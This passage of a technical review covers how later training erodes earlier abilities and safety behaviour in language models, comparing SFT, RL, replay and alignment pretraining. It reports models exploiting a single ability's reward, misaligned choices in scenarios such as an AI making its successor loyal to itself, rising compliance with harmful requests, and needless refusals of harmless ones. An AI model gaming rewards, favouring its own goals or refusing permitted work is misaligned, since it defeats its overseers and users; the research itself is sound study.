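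The final stage of the *ACLArena* sequence trained on neither mathematics nor search, yet both scores rose. But a model can improve on a test without recovering anything it learned before. Instruction training alone raised the base model's search score from 13.3 to 26.4. The full sequence ended 7.1 points higher, which suggests that some search training survived. On two other sets of search tests, however, the full sequence did no better than instruction training alone, scoring 44.9 against 45.1 on simpler questions and 25.0 against 25.3 on questions that require several facts.

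The evidence that mathematical ability was suppressed is stronger. Instruction training lowered the base model's AIME score from 6.5 to zero, but it raised the sequentially trained model's score from 6.0 to 10.2. The sequentially trained model therefore probably kept some ability from its earlier mathematics training that did not show in its score after the e-commerce stage. Still, it regained only about a quarter of the points it had lost in that stage.

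Cai and colleagues report a more extreme drop. When they trained Qwen on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following, its mathematics score fell from 60.0 after the second stage to 0.9 after the third. When chat came before mathematics, the score stayed at 59.9. Yet the model that scored 0.9 did better on general knowledge and reasoning than the model trained on chat before mathematics (35.3 against 30.4), so it seems unlikely that it had forgotten even grade-school arithmetic. It may have stopped giving answers in a form that the mathematics tests could score.

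Briefly retraining the model on the old domain would test for suppression more directly. If the ability was only suppressed, the model should relearn it much faster than the base model first learned it.

### How much did the supervised warm-ups contribute?

In *ACLArena*, SFT usually moved the weights three to seven times as far as RL did, so the SFT warm-ups could plausibly have caused the forgetting. To see when the model's predictions changed, the researchers saved answers the model wrote after its mathematics stage. They ran each later model over the same text and recorded how often its most probable next token was unchanged.

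The mathematics model was nearly certain at most positions, and the later models almost always agreed with it there. The changes were concentrated at uncertain positions (entropy of at least 0.5), which made up 4.8% of the tokens in the AIME answers.

| Model | Agreement at uncertain positions |
|---|---|
| After the search warm-up | 73.8% |
| After search RL | 73.8% |
| After the e-commerce warm-up | 67.2% |
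| After e-commerce RL | 67.2% |
| After instruction-following RL | 66.8% |

Nearly all the changes in these predictions came with SFT, but larger changes did not bring larger losses in test scores. The search warm-up changed 26% of the predictions, and the search stage as a whole lowered the AIME score by 2.5 points. The e-commerce warm-up reduced agreement by a further 7 points, and the e-commerce stage as a whole lowered the AIME score by 17.3. Instruction-following RL changed almost none of the predictions, but the search score more than doubled.

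The warm-ups may therefore have caused most of the forgetting, but measuring their share would require running the mathematics and search tests after each warm-up, before RL.

### Why on-policy training tends to forget less

Controlled comparisons give independent reasons to suspect SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models that could already act as assistants. Each run trained a model on one task: instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT used correct answers from a larger Llama model. RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

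The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the target task and the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
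| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Lower learning rates reduced forgetting under SFT, but then the models usually failed to reach the same score on the target task.

Chen and colleagues then investigated why RL forgot less than SFT. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except when Llama trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL method, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. The most important factor was whether the training answers came from the current model. SFT on the original model's correct answers still caused severe forgetting, whereas SFT on answers that the current model generated at the start of each pass caused little or none. A developer may therefore get much of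 the benefit of on-policy training without generating new answers for every update.

The source of the answers matters because SFT pushes hardest towards answers that the model would almost never give, while RL mostly reinforces answers that it already gives fairly often. Suppose a softmax assigns an answer the probability *p*, and *z* is the answer's score before the softmax. SFT on that answer pushes *z* up with a gradient of 1 − *p*. If RL gives this answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, the average reward is *p*, and its gradient with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.5, the gradients are 0.5 for SFT and 0.25 for RL. When *p* is 0.001, they are 0.999 and about 0.001. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards narrows this difference but does not remove it.

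*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes this as RL's tendency to find solutions close to the original model. It illustrates the tendency with a small network that labels images of digits and is rewarded whenever its label has the same parity as the digit. For a picture of a 4, suppose the original network gives 40% to "4", 10% to "8" and 50% to odd labels. It could reach perfect accuracy by doubling the first two to 80% and 20%, which gives a KL divergence from the original of log 2, or 0.69. A network trained by SFT to always answer "8" would be equally accurate, but its divergence would be log 10, or 2.30.

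In this small network, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether training used SFT or RL. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL, so the advantage is not specific to RL.

They found a similar but weaker relationship in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, where the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, so one badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the result. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which would account for about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit.

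### When RL still forgets

On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. Cai and colleagues used no SFT, yet mathematics training lowered Llama's chat score from 29.2 to −0.1. The drop in mathematics scores that Ding and colleagues measured also happened during a sequence of RL stages.

The two Llama experiments are easiest to compare on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues' assistant model had a win rate of 41.6% before RL and between 41.2% and 43.1% afterward, depending on the target task. The win rate of Cai and colleagues' base model fell from 15.6% after chat training to 6.5% after mathematics training. One possible reason for the difference is that the assistant model had learned to chat during its developer's extensive training, while the base model had learned in about 240 RL updates. The two groups also used different rewards and settings, so the comparison can't isolate the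 cause.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests another limit. They represented a model's answers as a distribution with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. RL moved the new hump to its target and left the old one almost intact, but it began to lose the old hump when the target was further away. If the model started with a single hump, RL forgot more than SFT. RL's advantage therefore depends on the model already having some behaviour that training can adapt to the new task.

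Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests of forgetting were too easy, because some used old datasets that the model had probably seen in pretraining and others used very similar tasks. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent and varied tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that models trained with standard RL still forgot earlier tasks. Adding GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

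In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on one manipulation task after another. Sequential RL worked very well, possibly because the tasks were similar. In one set of tasks, RL with LoRA lost 0.3 percentage points on earlier tasks, compared with 78.7 for SFT. But RL without LoRA lost 40.9 points, so on-policy training alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. The model trained without LoRA finished with an average success rate of 7.3%, which suggests that its training had broken down.

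Luo and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why the usual KL penalty can fail. Let *K* be the KL divergence of the new model from the old one, averaged over prompts from the old task, with answers that the old model samples. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success rate on the old task can change by at most

$$\sqrt{K/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points, while a divergence of 2 or more sets no limit. The usual penalty does not limit *K* directly, because it uses only the new task's prompts. A developer who trains on mathematics after chat could keep a few hundred chat prompts and measure the divergence on those, even without training on them.

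## What remains of safety training after later training

When developers call a trained behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests "stable", they may mean any of three things. The refusal rate may have levelled off by the end of training, so that stopping a few hundred updates earlier or later would hardly change it. The rate may stay about the same when somebody fine-tunes the finished model on harmless data. Or the model may also refuse dangerous requests unlike those in its safety data. A model can have one kind of stability without the others. For example, a refusal rate that levels off at 95% during safety training could still fall to 60% after a customer fine-tunes the model on mathematics.

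### Safety first or safety last

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on pairs of tasks in both orders. Each stage consisted of 100 SFT updates, and the results are averages over three runs.

Each pair combined a capability task with a safety task. The capability task used either school science questions (ARC) or one of two sets of common-sense questions (CQA and CQA2). The safety task was ToxiGen, BBQ or SaFeRDialogues. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic. BBQ contains questions that invite a stereotyped answer, and in half of its training examples the right answer is that the context doesn't give enough information. SaFeRDialogues trains the model to reply gracefully when somebody objects to an offensive remark.

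The first number in each cell below is the drop in safety-task accuracy, in percentage points, when the safety task was trained first. The second is the drop in capability-task accuracy when that task was trained first.

| Safety task | With ARC | With CQA | With CQA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.9 / 0.1 | 4.0 / −0.1 | 38.1 / 9.3 |
| BBQ | 43.5 / 1.0 | 46.9 / 16.9 | 13.5 / 7.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 4.4 / −1.0 |

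The safety task lost more than the capability task in all nine pairs, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8 points respectively. Some of this asymmetry comes from how far above chance the model started on each task. CQA2 questions have yes-or-no answers, and the model got 61% of them right, so its accuracy could fall only about 11 points before it was guessing. On ToxiGen, which also has two possible answers, it started at 91%. When these two tasks were paired, CQA2 lost 84% of its margin above chance and ToxiGen lost 92%, so the two training orders did similar damage. When CQA2 was paired with BBQ, the capability task, CQA2, lost 67% of its margin and BBQ lost 21%. The asymmetry is much clearer when ToxiGen or BBQ is paired with ARC or CQA.

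BBQ scores may also have fallen so much because training on ARC and CQA, whose questions always have a definite answer, taught the model to stop choosing "can't answer". If half of the test questions are ambiguous, as in the training data, a model that never chose "can't answer" but got the clear questions right would score about 50%. The actual scores were 55% after training on ARC and 51% after training on CQA.

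Ung and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more for some demographic groups than for others. They define biased forgetting as a group's drop in accuracy minus the average drop. The largest gap was 10.1 points, when CQA2 followed ToxiGen. Accuracy on statements about Muslims fell most after all three capability tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst of the 13 groups. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were always among the four worst of nine categories. This consistency is unlikely to be due to chance. However, after CQA2 the model was close to guessing on ToxiGen. If it gave most statements the same label, each group's score would depend largely on how many of its test statements were toxic.

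The safety tasks may have been more fragile because of the curvature of their loss. The model's loss curved more sharply after training on ToxiGen or BBQ than after any other task, so a change to the weights of the same size could do more damage. Across the six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though six tasks are too few to establish a general rule. A higher learning rate in the second stage also caused more forgetting.

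### What later experiments found

None of these safety tasks required the model to refuse a request. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested refusals directly. They started with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models that were already trained as assistants, and fine-tuned LoRA adapters on code completion, summaries in German and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Each task had 5,000 training examples. Before training and after each stage, they measured how often the model complied with 240 harmful requests.

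Harmful compliance ended higher than it started in every task order. On average, it rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the later tasks. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when they came first, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points when they came last.

The damage from one dataset therefore depends on what came before it. This does not necessarily contradict the additive pattern that Bhandari and colleagues reported in the DPO margins. The same shift in log-probability changes few answers when a model is much more likely to refuse than to comply, but it changes many when the two are almost equally likely.

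The other half of the asymmetry, that capabilities mostly survive later safety training, holds less well for assistant models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. MMLU accuracy fell by about two points or less, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.3 to 43.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64.3 to 51.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Putting safety training last can therefore also reduce capabilities, and most of the loss would not show up in a test of knowledge alone.

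### Protecting general ability during safety training

Sun and colleagues propose a method called OGPSA to reduce this cost. It changes the safety gradient in three steps:

1. Compute one gradient on a small set of general examples about helpfulness and another on a set about truthfulness. About 100 to 200 examples per set are enough.
2. Find the plane that contains these two gradients.
3. Remove the part of each safety gradient that lies in this plane, and update the model with the rest.

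The software recomputes the plane every 5 updates in DPO and every 30 in SFT. To first order, the safety update then leaves both general losses unchanged. PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, but OGPSA removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general gradients even when they agree. For example, if the only general gradient points along (1, 0), OGPSA turns safety gradients of (−3, 4) and (3, 4) both into (0, 4). PCGrad would leave (3, 4) unchanged, which would improve both objectives.

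In the table, StrongReject and WildChat are safety tests, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. Higher scores are better in every column. The training data for the replay runs included 10,000 general examples.

| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | – |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 34.0% |
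| Qwen, with replay | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 19.0% |
| Qwen, with OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 42.7% |
| Llama, before | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 | – |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 19.7% |
| Llama, with replay | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 4.1 | 16.8% |
| Llama, with OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 33.0% |

The average gain is a poor summary because it is the mean percentage change over ten tests, and a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. On Qwen, SimpleQA contributes 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which OGPSA beats plain training. On Llama, it contributes 15.8 points, more than OGPSA's entire lead of 13.2. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the separate scores.

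The IFEval results are better evidence for the method. OGPSA avoided nearly all of the drop on Qwen and 60% of it on Llama, although Llama also lost 13.6 points on WildChat.

Replay may look weak here because it used too many general examples, which could have diluted the safety training. In the SFT stage, adding them raised the training text from 4.0 to 25.2 million tokens, so about 84% of it was general. A smaller share might have worked better. Replay also took 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes for OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT.

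### How much safety data to replay

When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, training on the customer's task comes after safety training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared methods for this setting from continual learning, the study of training on tasks in turn without forgetting earlier ones. They first trained Llama 2 on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code. For methods that reuse safety data, they supplied an amount equal to 5% of the task data.

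One of these methods, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores the safety-trained model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, along with the old examples. During later training it minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits on a stored example, $z$ is the stored logits and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The model learns to reproduce its earlier predictions, including how probable it found the alternatives.

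A-GEM uses the stored examples only to compute a safety gradient, and removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with it. Refresh replays the stored examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update. The other three methods store no examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for safety. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activations on the new data close to their old values. MagMax merges the two stages' weight changes after training.

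Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, then the task score.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
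| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

The three methods that reuse safety data protected safety best. DER lowered task scores only slightly. Its 2.8-point loss in mathematics was measured on 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

These runs leave out the obvious baseline of mixing the safety examples into the task data. Alssum and colleagues did include it when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. Across the three tasks, 5.8% to 7.2% of answers were unsafe with mixing, 1.7% to 5.9% with DER, and 1.2% to 6.6% with Lisa, which alternates between the two datasets. A-GEM was much less reliable, at 6.8% to 16.6%. The figures for LwF are identical to those for clean data on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

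DER needed very little safety data. In the mathematics experiment with harmful data, cutting the number of safety examples from 250 to 50 (1% of the task data) raised unsafe answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### The cost in needless refusals

In the same runs, models trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, while models trained with ordinary fine-tuning refused about 1%. Without the rate before fine-tuning, it isn't clear whether DER preserved needless refusals or added them.

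Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured that rate and also tested two forms of replay, separately and together. They mixed 500 stored examples into each task, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. One version of the model trained on the stored answers with the ordinary SFT loss, another only matched the original model's logits, as in DER, and a third did both. The table averages three task orders. The last two columns show refusals on two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-Hard.

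| Model and method | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless, XSTest | Refuses harmless, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, before | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
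| Llama, stored answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Matching logits preserved the original model's behaviour, so it kept Llama safe but left Mistral complying with almost half of the harmful requests. DER did so well in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues partly because their model had just learned to refuse. Training on stored answers amounted to three further rounds of safety training, which made both models safer than they were at the start but also far more likely to refuse harmless requests.

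This drawback is hardly visible in the task scores. Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Making half the stored examples harmful and half harmless lowered Mistral's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 points in two task orders, and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between refusals and harmful compliance without storing more examples.

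Ordinary fine-tuning also cut Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests from 72.4% to 11.1% on the harder set. Customers might welcome that change, but the model also became much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Whether a few examples can restore lost behaviour

A developer can also train on the safety data again after the later task. Ung and colleagues added this third stage to their safety-then-capability runs and found that 5% of the original safety data, about 110 examples for ToxiGen and BBQ, nearly restored safety performance. Accuracy on the capability task fell only slightly.

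Such quick recovery suggests suppression, but the base model might learn just as fast from the same 110 examples, since the tasks have only two or three possible answers.

Repeating the capability task in a fourth stage would also show whether forgetting decreases the second time, as the linear theory of Evron and colleagues predicts if one set of weights can serve both tasks. Comparing this cycle with a single stage that mixes in the same 5% would test alternating against joint training directly.

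Harmful compliance can also fall without any new safety data. It fell by 2.5 to 15 points during the code stage in all four of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs that ended with code and used no replay. The models may have recovered some refusals, or they may have become worse at writing harmful answers, for instance by replying with code.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found that in tests of pretrained knowledge, some models trained on code put their answers inside a program or gave a number where the test required a letter. The test counted these answers as wrong, although the model may still have known the correct one.

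They measure forgetting one question at a time, as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Some of these changes are only luck, so for questions with *k* options they subtract

$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b),$$

where *a* is the accuracy before training and *b* the accuracy afterwards. The fraction estimates how many answers were lucky guesses. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions is 70% both before and after, but 15% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. The correction is 3%, so forgetting is 12%, even though the average did not move.

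This correction can be too small. A model that knows the same 60% of answers before and after, and guesses the rest, also scores 70% both times. But 7.5% of its answers change from right to wrong by chance, so the corrected forgetting is still 4.5% even though the model has forgotten nothing.

Even so, across almost 30 combinations of model and training, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Losses were larger on questions about culture and general knowledge, and in some models trained on a narrow range of data. Larger models usually forgot less. These results concern knowledge and don't show that refusals are equally durable. The method would suit refusals well, though, because refusing one dangerous request does not make up for complying with another. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have published their models' individual answers, so somebody could apply the method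 to their runs.

### Introducing alignment data during pretraining

If later training erodes safety, a developer might try to build it in before fine-tuning begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that face high-stakes decisions and choose the aligned action.

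The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system designing its successor must decide whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. Synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios, and Tice and colleagues held back the rest to test generalization.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on more than 250,000 pairs. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on them throughout. On the scenarios the documents did not cover, the rates were 31% and 7%.

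The experiment also varied when the documents appeared. The table shows misaligned choices on the covered scenarios.

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
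| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Just after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Documents that came late had the strongest immediate effect but lost more of it in post-training. Without a system prompt, misaligned choices rose by 14 to 18 points in the two late versions and by 4 in the version that started early. The early version also had eleven times as much synthetic text, so its smaller rise may not show that early training lasts longer. The two late versions had equal amounts, and the later of the two did better after post-training.

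A parallel set of models was trained on documents about misaligned AI systems instead. When these documents appeared throughout pretraining, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 51% before post-training to 27% afterwards without a system prompt, below the 35% rate for the model trained without synthetic documents. When they appeared only in midtraining or just after it, the rate fell from 67% and 74% respectively to about 45%, still well above 35%. Starting early, then, does not by itself guarantee that a behaviour will last.

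Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rate of misaligned choices stayed close to its level at the end of post-training. This is good news, since some earlier work had predicted that models would drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. But the rate was also steady in models trained without the alignment documents, so the test can't show that early data adds protection. The test also measured choices in written scenarios, whereas the earlier experiments measured refusals, which harmless fine-tuning did erode.

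The documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by two to four points. They did not prevent the broader misalignment that can follow training on narrowly unsafe data. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Which schedules have faced which test

The evidence is uneven across the three meanings of stable. In this table, replay counts as a form of joint training.

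| Meaning of stable | Sequential | Joint | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of training | Tests mostly at the end of each stage | Tests of oscillating penalty weights | Tests within repeated cycles |
| Under further benign training | Ung and colleagues, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Alssum and colleagues, Tice and colleagues | Only while replay continues | No test after the cycles end |
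| Across kinds of prompt | Several sets of harmful and harmless requests | The same sets, with replay | Similar sets, for Lisa |

The second row matters most to a company that releases a model's weights, because it can't make customers replay its safety data. The useful experiment would be to train three copies of a model on the same safety and capability data, each with a different schedule, and then fine-tune all three on the same harmless task without replay. None of these studies ran that experiment. Ung and colleagues came closest, but their third stage ended with safety data, and they did not train the model further.

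For the third row, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured compliance on four sets of harmful requests. Without replay, compliance rose on all four, by 17 to 33 percentage points for Mistral and 12 to 28 for Llama. Replay with both losses kept compliance at or below 8.3% on every set. On one set, however, Llama's rate was 4.7%, slightly above its original 4.1%, so a model can look safer than before on one set and not on another.

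All these prompts were single requests or short scenarios. An agent that uses tools over many steps can do harm without receiving an openly harmful request, and earlier studies that Tice and colleagues cite found that safeguards can break down in such settings. The models Tice and colleagues trained were too weak to work as agents, and the other experiments on forgotten safety training did not include agentic tasks either.

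## What model developers report about their own schedules

Companies usually train each large model only once, so their technical reports describe a schedule and the reasons for it but seldom include a second run with a different schedule. The reports still show which problems developers ran into and how their methods have changed.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 assistant model, with RL on human preferences. During RL, its scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation fell. OpenAI reduced these losses by adding a gradient on pretraining text to every RL update, which is joint training with replay. This method worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

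Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023 as a series of versions, collecting new human preferences along the way. The third version learned only from answers that the second had generated, and researchers noticed from reading its answers that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It reported that this fixed the problem but published no figures for the decline or the recovery.

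Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) in six rounds of SFT followed by DPO. By Meta's description, the SFT in each round starts from the pretrained model, so only data carries over between rounds, including answers from the best models so far. The schedule therefore differs from alternating training with long phases, in which each phase continues from the previous weights. It avoids overwriting earlier rounds, though a behaviour can still disappear if its examples drop out of the data.

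### Training one domain after another

Since late 2025, developers have disagreed about whether to run RL on several domains one at a time or together. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for training on one domain at a time. After SFT, the NVIDIA team trained its 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with RL on human preferences, precise instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair, in that order.

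They trained in separate stages partly for practical reasons. A simple rule can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but checking a program means running it. In the programming stage, checking one batch took 1,172 seconds, or 416 after they made the checks asynchronous. In a mixed batch, the program checks could hold up the mathematics answers. Separate stages also allow different settings for each subject. For example, a reward of −1 for switching languages in the middle of an answer worked in mathematics but harmed programming, where they used 0 instead.

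They also give four reasons why RL should resist forgetting:

- The model generates its own training answers, so it keeps producing old behaviour that still earns a reward.
- RL rewards good outcomes and doesn't force the model to copy one exact answer.
- The rewards overlap, because accurate and concise answers score well in most domains.
- The stages share few prompts and run from general to specialized, so general training cannot overwrite specialized skills.

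The first reason is incomplete. The model generates answers only to the current stage's prompts, so the mathematics stage neither samples nor rewards its chat answers. No stage used a KL penalty to limit changes to those answers either.

The scores nevertheless held up well. The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering. ArenaHard tests chat, LiveCodeBench tests competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software.

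| Test | SFT | Preferences | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |

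The chat score ended 4.1 points below its peak, while each of the other scores ended at least as high as it was after its own stage. Preference training raised the programming score by 10.6 points without using any programming prompts, probably because it made answers shorter and less repetitive.

The large exception is instruction following, which fell 20.8 points during preference training. Wang, Lee and colleagues explain that the reward model favours qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. The next stage reversed the drop because it trained directly on instruction following. If that stage had come first, no later stage would have reversed the drop. The researchers tried that order on a related model and got much worse results, but they give no figures.

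The conflict also ran the other way. In early experiments, a reward that checked only the constraints lowered the chat score, since a badly written summary could earn full marks by staying under its word limit. For this model, they therefore combined the two objectives in one reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the answer meets the constraints}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

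Here *z* is the reward model's score, standardized within the group of answers to the same prompt. An average answer that meets the constraints gets a reward of 1.5, one a standard deviation better gets 1.73, and an excellent answer that breaks a constraint gets 0. So the developers of this sequential schedule trained on both objectives at once where the two clearly conflicted.

They also report that mathematics training gave very similar results with or without the instruction stage before it, and that leaving mathematics prompts in the preference stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by about 2%. The sequence worked, but the stage-by-stage results include no model trained on all five domains together, so they don't show whether it was better than mixing the domains.

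### Mixing domains in every update

In late 2025, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one RL stage for DeepSeek-V3.2. One reason it gave was the risk of forgetting between separate stages. It did not publish a comparison of single-stage and multi-stage training.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes joint training on a data mixture that also changes over time. Every stage includes reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general requests, but the mixture gradually shifts from reasoning and general data toward agent and coding data. The prompts also become longer and harder. The description of the method doesn't compare this schedule with a sequential run, although the developers do publish comparisons for parts of the model's architecture elsewhere.

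SK Telecom, a Korean company, reached a similar view while training a model with 688 billion weights. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), when RL targeted a single ability, the model often learned to exploit that ability's reward and got worse at everything the stage left out. Every RL stage therefore combined instruction following, human preferences and tool use. The report gives no scores for the runs that went wrong.

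Between stages, the developers tested the model, looked for its weakest behaviours and added data to improve them. This resembles a greedy task order, with human judgement in place of a formula. They also normalized each reward separately before summing them. Otherwise, a reward that varied between 0 and 10 could outweigh one that varied between 0 and 1.

These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. All five of NVIDIA's RL stages use much the same format, with one written answer to one prompt. Even its software stage trained the model to write a repair after seeing the relevant files, rather than to explore and edit a project over many steps. MiniMax and SK Telecom also trained on tasks in which the model calls tools and responds to the results. That difference in format may cause more interference, and the worst forgetting in *ACLArena* also came with a stage that used many tools.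 Testing this explanation would require running both schedules on the same domains.

### Distilling separately trained specialists

A third approach keeps the domains apart for most of training and combines them at the end. It is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and it works as follows:

1. The developer trains a separate copy of one shared model on each domain, which produces a set of specialists.
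2. Another copy, the student, answers prompts drawn from all the domains.
3. For each answer, the specialist in that domain computes how probable it finds every possible next token, at each point in the student's text.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's.

For one answer, the loss is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot \mid h_t)\big),$$

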